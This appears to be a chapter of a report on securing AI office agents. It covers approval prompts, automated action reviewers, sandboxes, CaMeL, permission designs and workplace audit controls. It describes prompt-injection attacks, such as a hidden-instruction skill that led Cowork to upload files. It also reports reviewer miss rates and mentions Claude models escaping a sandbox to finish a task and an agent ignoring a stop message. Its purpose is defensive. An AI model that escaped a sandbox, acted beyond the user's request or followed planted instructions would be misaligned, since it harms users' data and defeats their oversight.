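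A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most requests may be harmless. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of all requests, and someone who always clicks "Allow" would approve 100%. A better test is to plant dangerous requests among ordinary ones and measure how often people refuse them. Researchers also need to know how often the same people refuse harmless requests, since someone who refused everything would catch every dangerous one.

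Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding job without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

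Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue cannot be the whole problem, because testers missed about five in six commands even early in a session.

The testers had less to lose than someone working on their own files, and Anthropic was making the case for its new default. But real users could catch dangerous commands three times as often as these testers and still miss most of them. Adding a person to the automated check would barely have helped, because the testers stopped only six commands that auto mode allowed. The two together would have stopped 943 instead of 937.

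Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before starting a job, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users probably reject some plans because they have changed their minds, but plans are also easier to follow than single commands, and there are fewer of them.

Agents can reduce approval fatigue by asking less often. When Anthropic added a sandbox in which Claude Code could run most commands without asking, approval prompts fell by 84%.

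Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt Claude more often. They seem to supervise the whole job and step in when it goes wrong. That can work well for a programmer who recognizes the early signs of trouble, but an office worker may not notice a problem until a client replies.

Users also reduce prompts by permanently approving a type of action, and they often approve too much. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any code in a language such as Python, which can do almost anything a computer can do. Similarly, permanently approving the send tool in office work lets an agent send any text to any recipient without asking.

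Narrower approval rules would help. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a ChatGPT user complains about approving every routine update to a project tracker and suggests approvals that cover only selected pages or the next 30 minutes.

### Prompts that an office worker can judge

Anthropic says non-programmers should not have to judge commands such as `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file whose name ends in ".tmp" in the current folder and its subfolders. Someone who doesn't know the notation cannot tell whether the command will delete temporary files or invoices.

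The same person can easily judge an email to Harlow because they know what Harlow pays and who works there, which the model may not. But the prompt has to show them the recipient and the text. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, the reporter clicked "Details" to review the exact email before clicking "Allow". A user in a hurry might skip that step.

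A useful prompt would show at least the following:

| Action | What the user needs to see |
|---|---|
| Send or forward an email | The sending account, every recipient's full address, the whole text including quoted messages, and any attachments |
| Change a meeting | The old and new times, the description, and who will get a notice |
| Share a file | Its name, who will get access, and whether they can edit it |
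| Delete files | How many, which ones, and whether the user can restore them |

The program should take these details from the tool call itself. If the agent writes the description, any misunderstanding it has will probably appear there too, and an agent under an attacker's influence might describe the action falsely.

Even with a good approval prompt, the user will not catch everything. If an email to the user's own finance department gives a false bank account for Harlow, the recipient is right and the text looks normal. The user would have to compare the account number with an old invoice to spot the error, so the prompt should also show where the agent found the number.

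With the "Allow with review" option in Claude's Slack app, the user approves each result before Claude posts it to the channel, according to Anthropic. A review like this would have let the user remove the cardiologist from the message to Dana. It is also easier for the user to judge the finished message than each search that led to it.

### How a second model reviews actions

In automated review, a separate model decides whether an action may run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design. Some actions skip the review, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project folder. For the rest, the reviewing model gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, including the one under review.

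Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the reviewer so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. Anthropic also withholds tool results because they may contain planted instructions, and relies on its probes to check them.

The review has two passes. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the model considers the same information again, reasoning step by step. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

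A reviewer that isn't shown tool results can't trace information that Claude got from them. Suppose the user asks Claude to send Harlow the contract, and Claude has taken a false address for Harlow from a planted email. The reviewer sees the request and the address, but not the email. It might still block the message because the address looks unfamiliar.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a programmer's request to "clean up" a proposed change does not give permission to overwrite the project's history. In an office, the reviewer might similarly treat "sort out Thursday" as permission to cancel a client's call.

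### What the error rates mean

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, which it calls overeager, and on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own staff. The reviewer missed 17% of the overeager actions and blocked 0.4% of the ordinary ones. Out of 1,000 actions, 10 of them overeager, these rates give the following results:

| Review | Overeager actions missed, out of 10 | Harmless actions blocked, out of 990 |
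|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| First pass only | 0.7 | 84 |
| Both passes | 1.7 | 4 |

The second pass prevents about 80 needless blocks and lets through one more overeager action. About two-thirds of the remaining blocks are correct. If only one action in 1,000 were overeager, about one block in six would be correct, and users might start to dismiss the warnings.

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate for actions like these could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

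An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a far higher miss rate. It used 128 requests that left the target, scale or risk of a job unclear, such as one to clean up old files. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 overreaching actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (19.8%), according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Of the 253 actions, 93 never reached the reviewing model, partly because edits to project files skip it. The model missed 70.3% of the overreaching actions it reviewed.

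The two results are compatible. In Anthropic's 52 cases, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the actions were probably easier to recognize as wrong. The independent test deliberately used unclear requests. Its judge was a Claude model with some human checking, and people might disagree with it about what those requests allowed. Office requests are often unclear too, so 17% is probably too optimistic for something like "cancel Thursday".

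Apollo Research, a British AI safety organization, attacked the reviewer with invented cases. Anthropic has since changed the reviewer, and the share of those attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Claude had caused serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and if they tend to pick manual approval for riskier work, those sessions would contain more harm even if both modes were equally good at preventing it.

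### OpenAI's auto-review

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reviewer that OpenAI built for Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox without asking for approval. When it tries to do something outside the sandbox, such as connect to a website, a second agent assesses the user's intent and the likely harm. According to OpenAI, auto-review is optional in ChatGPT's desktop app, which asks the user by default.

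In an illustration based on OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 Codex actions stayed inside the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. An automated reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found another way in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. It refused 90.3% of invented overeager actions and 99.3% of invented prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code or send data out. The refusal rate for prompt injections was 90.2% when attempts to delete or tamper with data were included, although OpenAI says many of the extra misses were too minor to block.

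OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of overeager actions and Anthropic's missed 17%, but the rates are hard to compare because OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving some commands, and that it does not check what Codex does inside the sandbox.

Anthropic paid the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare the two products in July, using 72 prompt injection scenarios with 10 attempts at each. No attack worked on the Claude models in auto mode. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol worked 5.83% of the time with auto-review on and 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and no review. OpenAI's reviewer therefore stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

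The test shows much less about Anthropic's reviewer. Without the reviewer, attacks on Anthropic's models succeeded 0.09% of the time, which left very few successful attacks for it to prevent. Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an older Claude model. OpenAI has updated auto-review since the test.

ChatGPT Work uses auto-review for important actions in connected apps, mainly to prevent unauthorized sharing. But the error rates above come from coding, and a reviewer that recognizes dangerous commands may be worse at recognizing when an email should not go to a particular person.

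### Approval when nobody is watching

When a scheduled task waits for approval, the delay can cause mistakes. If Claude prepares an email at 7:30 offering Harlow a call on Thursday at 2:00, and the user approves it at noon, someone else may have booked that time by then. The agent should check the calendar again before it sends the message.

Giving permission in advance avoids the delay, but it means approving emails before they are written. In Claude, the user can allow a tool for every run of one scheduled task. Mistral's *Schedule tasks* tells users to set the relevant actions to "Always allow" for the connector, which seems to cover their other tasks too. Anthropic advises people not to schedule tasks that send messages or make purchases.

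If the daily brief only saves drafts, the work still happens overnight and only the sending waits for the user.

### Stopping an agent

To stop an agent, the user has to notice the problem and give a command that takes effect before the next action. An ordinary chat message may not be enough, as Summer Yue found when OpenClaw kept clearing out her inbox. A stop control should be part of the program that runs the agent's loop, so that it does not depend on the model reading and obeying a message.

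An agent can also act faster than the user can stop it. If it trashes two emails a second and the user needs a minute to notice and find the stop button, 120 are already in the trash. A single tool call can move hundreds of messages at once, and stopping the agent afterward does not move them back.

Many people's first reaction would be to close the laptop, but that doesn't stop a Cowork task running on Anthropic's servers. Each way of stopping an agent leaves something running or in place:

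| What the user does | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Closes the laptop | Access to that computer's files and browser | The cloud session, including its access to Gmail and Slack |
| Stops the task | The current work | Other tasks and future scheduled runs |
| Pauses or deletes a scheduled task | Future runs of that task | Other tasks that use the same account |
| Tightens an app's permissions in ChatGPT | Some actions without a prompt | The connection to the account |
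| Disconnects the account | Access through that connection | Access through a browser where the user is still signed in |

In an emergency, the user should stop the task first, then pause its schedule and disconnect the account. If a ChatGPT task starts whenever an email arrives and the user stops only the current run, the next email could start it again. OpenAI says pausing or deleting the task stops it from processing new mail, and that disconnecting Gmail also ends the related monitoring of the mailbox.

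## Technical limits on what the agent can reach and send

Approval prompts, automated reviewers and stop buttons work only if a person or a model recognizes a bad action in time. A hard limit doesn't depend on that. If an agent's environment contains no copy of a password, the agent cannot send the password, even if it misunderstands the job, follows a careless user's instruction, or is hijacked by an attacker. Anthropic therefore recommends limiting the environment first and relying on the model's training second.

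The limits must also hold when the agent tries to get around them to finish its task. Anthropic has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to complete a task. It finds that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at getting around restrictions.

A hard limit also blocks useful actions. If an agent can't send email, so that it can't leak the Harlow contract by email, someone else has to send the contract to Harlow.

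### Cowork's original sandbox

Anthropic isolated Cowork more strictly than Claude Code because office workers are less able to judge the commands an agent wants to run. The January 2026 version ran Claude on the user's computer inside a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. Claude could see only two folders on the real computer, the one the user had chosen and one containing Claude settings.

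Engineers call connecting a folder in this way "mounting" it. Cowork has three modes for mounted folders:

| Mode | What Claude can do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Open files | Claude passes on something private |
| Read-write, no deleting | Open, create and change files | Claude also overwrites the text of a contract |
| Read-write | Open, create, change and delete files | Claude also deletes the contract |

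All three modes let Claude read everything in the folder, so the choice of folder matters more for privacy than the choice of mode. The software also has to check where shortcuts lead, because a shortcut inside an approved folder can point to a file outside it.

The user's passwords and other credentials stayed in the keychain on the user's computer, outside the virtual machine. Claude got a temporary session token with fewer permissions, which Anthropic could revoke without affecting the user's own login. Egress controls let the virtual machine's traffic reach only approved internet domains. Two of the six main protections worked from outside the virtual machine, so they would have held even if Claude had gained full control inside it.

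### Moving parts out, then moving to the cloud

At first, the agent loop also ran inside the virtual machine. If the machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and Claude could not help fix the problem. Anthropic moved the loop onto the real computer, so that only commands and code ran inside the virtual machine.

It also moved local MCP servers, which are connectors that run on the user's computer, out of the virtual machine. They had been hard to audit there, and some needed to work with other programs on the computer. They now run like any other software the user installs, so the virtual machine would not confine a malicious one.

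Anthropic says moving the loop onto the real computer had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still restricts the code Claude runs. But Claude can also open and change files without running code. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says the loop handles those requests, and the app's own permission checks limit them to the connected folders. Those checks may be sound, but in Anthropic's experience, the flaws have generally been in its own additions rather than in widely used isolation software.

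In cloud sessions, the agent's loop runs inside a sandbox again, this time on Anthropic's servers. Each session gets a new sandbox, which Anthropic destroys when the session ends. Outgoing traffic has to pass through a proxy, a program that checks each request and that nothing inside the sandbox can change or bypass. Connector tokens never enter the sandbox, because other Anthropic servers make the calls to Gmail or Slack.

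Since October 6, 2026, all new Cowork tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans have run in the cloud, and users cannot switch back, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*. When a task needs a file from a connected folder, Claude fetches a copy through the desktop app.

The move to the cloud keeps code that breaks out of the sandbox off the user's computer, where it might access family photos and saved passwords. But the files Claude opens now leave the computer, and the user depends on Anthropic to protect the connector tokens, much as the Vercel employee depended on Context.ai. Anthropic directs people who want to run new tasks on their own computer to Claude Code, which it designed for users who can read commands.

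### The January 2026 file theft

Two days after Cowork's launch, the security company PromptArmor showed how an attacker could use it to steal files. In the demonstration, a user connected a folder of confidential real estate documents. The user then gave Claude a document that looked like a skill for analyzing such files, perhaps one found on an online forum, but contained hidden instructions.

When the user asked Claude to analyze the folder, Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the largest file to the attacker's account at Anthropic. The file contained financial figures and partial Social Security numbers. Claude never asked for approval, according to PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*.

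The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a small model, but a similar attack worked on Opus 4.5, which was known to resist injections better. The researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the underlying flaw in Claude's ordinary chat. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged his report but not fixed the problem. Anthropic had told Cowork users to watch for suspicious actions, which PromptArmor and Willison considered unfair to expect of people who don't program.

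The virtual machine worked as designed. Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's servers, so their domain was on the approved list. The egress control let the upload through because it was going to that domain, without checking whose account would receive the file.

Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes requests to Anthropic only if they carry the session's own token. The hidden instructions had supplied the attacker's credential, which the proxy now rejects. Anthropic put the check inside the machine because its servers could not distinguish Cowork requests from other customer requests.

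Anthropic concluded that approving a domain means approving everything an agent can do there. An administrator who approves a file-sharing site so that Claude can download a supplier's price list may also let Claude upload the company's files to a stranger's account on the same site. A safer rule would specify the account and the permitted action as well as the domain.

In July 2026, researchers reported two more flaws in Cowork's local sandbox. One exposed files across a Mac, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*. The other was on Windows, and Anthropic did not consider it a security issue, according to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026).

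### Why a sandbox helps less once mail is connected

For Enterprise organizations, Cowork's sandbox has no internet access by default. If a company keeps that setting and connects Gmail, a script that Claude writes can't contact any website. But Claude can still email the Harlow contract to a stranger, because the Gmail connector doesn't use the sandbox's network.

Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* warns that the network rules do not apply to connectors, Claude's browser extension, or Claude's web search and page-fetching tools. When companies run Claude's desktop app through another AI provider, however, the list of approved domains does cover page fetching, but not web search, according to Anthropic.

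The January fix would not stop a hijacked agent from sending a malicious email either. The stolen file was sent with the attacker's credential, which a proxy can recognize as foreign, but a hijacked agent sends email from the user's own account, with a valid token and a tool the user has switched on. Blocking the email would require a limit based on its recipient or contents.

Keeping the connector's token outside the sandbox leaves a similar gap. The agent cannot copy the token and give it to an attacker to use later, but during the session it can still have Anthropic's servers search the mailbox or send a message, within the user's settings.

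If a planted email tricks Claude into running a harmful program, the sandbox still prevents that program from reading files outside the connected folders, unless the sandbox itself has a flaw.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta published a simple rule for such agents in October 2025. According to Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

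- A: it processes input that could come from an attacker;
- B: it can reach private data or sensitive systems;
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a job needs all three properties, the agent needs supervision by a person or another reliable check. The rule builds on the lethal trifecta but covers more kinds of harm, because property C includes actions such as deleting a file or moving a meeting.

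Meta describes three ways to apply the rule to a hypothetical email assistant. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A. It could work without real private data, for example in a test account, which removes B. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, which restricts C.

A real mailbox is full of private data, so anyone who wants a useful inbox assistant has to restrict A or C. Restricting A is difficult. An attacker could take over the email account of a trusted sender, such as Harlow's accounts office, and a trusted colleague might forward a stranger's message. An assistant that read only trusted senders would also ignore new customers. Restricting C is usually more practical, which is why the three setups at the end of this section differ in what the agent can write or send.

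An agent can sometimes do a job in stages. In Meta's example, an agent starts on the open internet without private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. For the daily brief, Claude could first collect news about Harlow, then lose its web access and open the mailbox. A planted instruction from a news site might still affect the brief, but Claude would have no way to send the mail out.

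Meta's post gives no figures for how many attacks the rule stops or how many tasks it prevents. Meta warns that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or false information in its answers, and that people may approve an action without checking it. In the study of professional testers, most approved a dangerous command, so an agent with all three properties and an approval prompt is riskier than the rule might suggest.

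### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, lets an agent use information from a stranger's email without letting the email determine the agent's actions. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models, only one of which reads untrusted text.

Suppose the user asks the agent to send Dana a summary of Harlow's latest email. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

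1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the email.
2. It writes a short program that finds Harlow's latest email, has a second model summarize it, and sends the summary to Dana.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. The second model reads the email and returns a summary, but it has no tools for sending anything.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks where the information came from and whether the company's policy allows the call.

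If the email contains an instruction to forward every invoice to a stranger, that instruction never reaches the planning model, so the model doesn't add that step to the program. This protection works even if neither model detects the attack.

The email can still corrupt the summary. If it gives a false bank account number, Dana may receive it. CaMeL can also enforce policies on where data may go, such as refusing to send private data to someone who isn't authorized to read it, but somebody has to write those policies.

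*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in teams of agents, without any such policies. The 949 attacks on each model succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Nearly all the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on which attacks succeeded 36.1% and 24.6% of the time without CaMeL. The success rate on Claude Fable 5 fell from 1.5% to zero, and on GPT-5.5 it was already zero without CaMeL.

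The attacks came from a fixed set. Attackers who adapt would probably succeed more often against the unprotected models, so the numbers understate what CaMeL could add for a strong model.

The remaining successful attacks happened when one agent included text from an outside source in its instructions to another agent. The second agent's planning model then treated the attacker's words as a request from its user. This matters for office products such as Cowork, which splits big jobs among sub-agents. A new version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data separately, and none of the attacks worked against it.

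Agents complete fewer tasks with CaMeL. In a separate test on industrial maintenance work, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models.

Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before it saw any data. If Harlow's email says that a colleague has the final figures, an ordinary agent would contact the colleague, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already included that possibility. If a tool returns data for the wrong month, the program may use them without detecting the error.

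A plan can include choices. For the daily brief, it might tell the second model to check each unread email for a meeting request and draft a reply if there is one. A stranger could then make the agent draft a reply by sending a fake meeting request, but the email couldn't make it forward invoices. Researchers call this branch steering, and it becomes more dangerous as plans include more choices. Peters-Gill and colleagues also note that CaMeL's software can miss some indirect ways outside data influences a later step.

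Plans for agents that operate a screen need many more branches, because the planning model has to prepare for pop-ups, login pages and buttons that it cannot see. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of about 40 branches per plan, compared with fewer than four for agents that call tools directly. The paper's version kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models on a standard test of computer tasks. An attacker could still steer it, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice to get the agent to click on it.

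### Permissions for a single task

An OAuth grant gives an agent the same permissions for every task. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorized to take. Task-specific permissions specify those actions. If the user asks the agent to offer Harlow a call on Thursday, the agent might get permission to read Harlow's messages and the calendar and to send one reply to Harlow. The software would block any other action, even one the Gmail grant allows.

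Progent derives the agent's permissions from the user's request and updates them during the task. DRIFT also limits the agent to a plan based on the request, and adds a model that looks for instructions that conflict with the request. ROPE checks where important details came from. For example, it may block a payment if the account number came from a stranger's email rather than from the user.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested these designs, CaMeL and six simpler defenses against an automated attacker. The attacker could see only whether an attack had worked, and it rewrote its message over six rounds. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, an old model that is easy to hijack, so they mainly show what each design can do with little resistance from the model itself. The completion rates are from tests without attacks. Some figures for ordinary tasks are calculated from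 the results for each type of task.

| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that worked | Open-ended tasks completed | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 52.4% | 46.7% | 59.1% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 7.7% | 6.7% | 12.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 6.4% | 18.3% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 4.4% | 43.3% | 2.9% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.3% or less | – | – |

CaMeL was the safest but also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, a newer model, the share fell from 89.5% to 38.6%. These losses are much larger than the ones Peters-Gill and colleagues found. Part of the gap may be because the tasks were different and their team gave the planning models full descriptions of what each tool returns.

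Progent slightly reduced the agent's performance on ordinary tasks, but on open-ended ones the agent completed just 4 of 60, compared with 28 without Progent. Software can't determine the right permissions from a request such as "do everything on my to-do list", because the user hasn't said what is on the list. Progent often allowed the agent only to read, which is safe but not enough to complete the tasks.

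ROPE had the best balance in the table, but four of its five authors also worked on AutoDojo, so an independent test would be useful. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ROPE lowered the share of open-ended tasks completed from 36.7% to 25.0%, a much larger drop than with GPT-4o-mini.

Vague requests were also riskier for agents without any defense. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 79.2% of the time when the user left the choice of action to something the agent would read, and 32.3% of the time when the request was fully specified. "Deal with Harlow's email" is therefore easier to exploit than "tell Harlow I'm free on Thursday at two". Users can reduce the risk by being specific, but this takes away some of the convenience of an office agent.

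### Restricted modes in current products

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is an optional setting that closes many of the routes by which ChatGPT could leak data. It limits web browsing to saved copies of pages, so ChatGPT doesn't contact the live site. It also stops ChatGPT from retrieving web images and turns off Deep Research and agent mode. The mode addresses routes that researchers have used to send data out, such as an image's web address in EchoLeak and a page request in ShadowLeak.

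On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode also blocks live access to outside services, and changes made through connected apps, when these conflict with its protections. A daily brief that needs live email, calendar and Slack data may therefore not work. In company-managed workspaces, administrators decide which apps and actions remain available.

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* advises administrators against allowing any action whose effects an attacker might see. It describes reading from a trusted app as less risky, but notes that the app can still supply the private data an attacker wants. By this standard, a tool that can email anyone is a poor fit for the mode.

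Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex, so turning it on does not give the same protection to office work done there. Users of personal accounts can also turn off the mode's protection for a single chat, which is convenient when a page won't load.

OpenAI does not claim that Lockdown Mode stops every leak, and a planted instruction can still make an answer wrong. Its guide doesn't give the rate at which attacks succeed or tasks fail in this mode, so users can't compare it with CaMeL or Progent. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, most users don't need the mode, which may be right for someone who uses ChatGPT to write recipes but is less convincing for someone who has connected a work mailbox.

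### Three setups for an inbox assistant

If a planted email in Tuesday's unread mail completely hijacks the agent, the damage depends on what the agent's tools allow. The table applies only if the agent has no web access, its code cannot reach the internet, and its answers don't load outside images. If any of these routes is open, even an agent that can only read email could leak the mailbox.

| Setup | What the hijacked agent could still do | What it could not do |
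|---|---|---|
| Read and summarize | Search the whole mailbox, hide urgent mail from the user, put false facts or a harmful link in the brief | Send, delete or change mail |
| Draft only | All of that, plus write misleading drafts or put private data in them | Send a draft without the user |
| Send to known contacts | All of that, plus send false or private messages to anyone on the list | Email an address that isn't on the list |

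**Read and summarize.** The main danger is that the user believes a false or incomplete brief. The agent could give false bank details for Harlow, save them in its memory, or leave out the bank's warning about a suspicious payment. It could read a password-reset code but would have no direct way to pass it on. The user can limit the damage by opening the original email before acting on anything important and by confirming new payment details by phone.

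This setup should also exclude other tools that can send private text to people, such as those that create calendar invitations or post in shared Slack channels.

With **draft-only** access, nothing leaves the account until the user clicks "Send". But the agent could add the attacker's address as a second recipient on a normal reply to Harlow, or quote another client's prices below the signature, and someone clearing 20 drafts before lunch could miss either change. The risk is greater if the agent can edit existing drafts, because the user may not reread a message they wrote themselves.

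This limit is firmer in Outlook than in Gmail, because an Outlook administrator can withhold permission to send, while Gmail's permission for drafts also covers sending.

**Letting the agent send only to known contacts** prevents the simplest theft, in which the agent forwards the mailbox to a stranger. But many of the people an attacker would like to deceive are already contacts. A hijacked agent could email the user's finance department from the user's real address and ask it to pay a false invoice. It could also send the salary list to the whole office or forward the attacker's planted email to colleagues whose agents would then read it.

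Safety depends heavily on which contacts the agent is allowed to email. A full address book may include former employees, old clients and people whose accounts an attacker controls. If the software adds everyone the user has answered, an attacker can get on the list by drawing a single reply. A fixed list of the user's team and two people at Harlow would be much safer, with the agent only drafting messages to everyone else.

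Gmail's scopes cannot restrict recipients, so the connector or the company's mail system has to enforce any list of allowed recipients. That list must also apply to copied recipients, forwarded messages, calendar invitations and shared files. It would also help to let the agent reply only to people already in a conversation, using only information from that conversation. The agent could then confirm a scheduled call by itself, but it would need the user's approval to attach a contract from another thread.

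## Workplace rules, records and responsibility

At work, the employer controls some of the agent's settings. An administrator can switch off a connector or require approval before the agent sends anything, and the user cannot override these settings. If something goes wrong, the same administrator may have to work out what the agent did, often from incomplete records.

### What an employer can control

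An employer can set limits in the service that holds the data and in the agent itself. Google Workspace administrators can block an outside app or restrict the Google data it may request. Microsoft administrators can stop employees from approving apps on their own, and Slack administrators can require approval before anyone installs an app. These rules can stop agents the company has never heard of. Such a rule could have kept the Vercel employee from connecting a work Google account to Context.ai.

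The agent's maker offers more detailed controls, but only for its own product. The table draws on Anthropic's help pages and OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*.

| What the employer decides | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Which services staff may connect | Owners choose the connectors, and Enterprise roles can narrow the choice | Administrators choose the apps, by role on Enterprise and Edu plans |
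| What the agent may do there | Owners can restrict the actions within each connector | For many apps, administrators can switch read and write actions on or off |
| Whether it may act without asking | Owners can remove Auto mode; "Always allow" is off by default for tools that change things | Administrators set the approval level; the standard workspace-wide menu leaves out "Allow all actions" |
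| Which files it may reach | Enterprise administrators can list the folders that staff may connect | Administrators can block whole shared drives or SharePoint sites |

Plans for smaller companies have looser default settings. Apps are on by default in ChatGPT Business, while Enterprise workspaces start with a selected set of apps and generally leave new ones off. Anthropic likewise turns on cloud sessions by default for Team plans but not for Enterprise plans. A ten-person firm with no IT department is probably the least likely to change these defaults.

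OpenAI lets administrators decide in advance whether to enable all new actions an app gains, only those that read data, or none. Enabling none guards against apps that gain tools after consent, as Claude's Gmail connector did.

OpenAI also lets a company narrow ChatGPT's request for Microsoft permissions before approving it. An administrator can remove optional permissions in ChatGPT, or switch off the actions that require the others. With Claude's standard connector, a company can narrow the permissions only after approving the request.

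In October 2026, OpenAI added controls on the content its live apps can reach, according to the *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. For example, an administrator can exclude Outlook messages that carry a chosen sensitivity label, but this control doesn't check labels inside attachments. The rules for Microsoft Teams cover a team's channels but not one-to-one chats.

Some settings cover less than an administrator might expect from their names. A Claude owner can stop new tasks from starting in Auto mode, but members who have already picked a mode keep it, and scheduled tasks aren't affected. To prevent all use of Auto mode, the owner has to switch off the mode itself. Changes to the list of allowed internet domains apply only to new sessions, so an administrator who blocks a domain during an incident also needs someone to stop the running task.

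Employers can also try to keep work accounts out of personal agents. A company that has verified its email domain can ask OpenAI to block employees from connecting work accounts, such as Gmail, to their personal ChatGPT accounts. Employees then have to use the company's ChatGPT workspace instead. The restriction covers a fixed list of apps and doesn't remove existing connections. It also doesn't affect other companies' agents, so the employer still needs a rule at Google to block those from Gmail.

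### What the records show

When Claude sends an email through the user's Gmail account, Harlow sees a message from the user. Google issued the access token to a particular app, so Google's records may distinguish the agent's requests from the user's own. That distinction disappears when Claude works in the user's browser. According to Anthropic, this traffic appears to websites to come from the user's device, even if the user directs the task from a phone.

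Many companies run security software on their computers that watches for suspicious programs. Cowork's virtual machine kept this software out, so it could detect that a virtual machine was running but not what Claude was doing inside. Anthropic lists this among the risks it missed. Cowork activity was also missing from audit logs and data exports at one point, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*.

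Anthropic has since closed part of the gap. A beta feature now lets companies run their own security sensor inside the virtual machine on Macs and Windows computers. The sensor doesn't cover cloud sessions, which run on Anthropic's servers, so companies depend on the records Anthropic provides for those.

| Record | Who can get it | What it contains | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowork log export | Team and Enterprise | Tool calls, times, errors and approval decisions | Leaves out the text by default |
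| Anthropic's Compliance API | Enterprise, for Cowork transcripts | Transcripts of Cowork sessions | Team plans can't get the transcripts |
| OpenAI's Compliance Platform | Enterprise and Edu | Conversations, and events from apps and workspace agents | Keeps logs for 30 days, and coverage varies by app |

Once an administrator sets it up, the Cowork export sends events to the company's own monitoring system and links every tool call to the prompt that started it. It also records whether the user approved a call or it ran automatically, and in Auto mode it includes the automated check's verdict. An investigator can therefore tell a user's approval from a model's decision, though approval doesn't show that the user read the message.

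By default, Claude Cowork's OpenTelemetry export leaves out prompts, answers and tool inputs. Companies can add them for sessions started in the desktop app, but not for scheduled tasks in the cloud or sessions started on the web or a phone, according to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*.

Suppose the daily brief runs in the cloud and Claude sends Harlow the wrong price. The export would show that a tool ran successfully at 7:31, but not the recipient or the text. Anthropic says the export also omits the names of connectors and their tools, so the user's company might not be able to tell whether Claude searched the mailbox or sent a message. The investigator would have to check the user's Sent folder or, on an Enterprise plan, retrieve the transcript.

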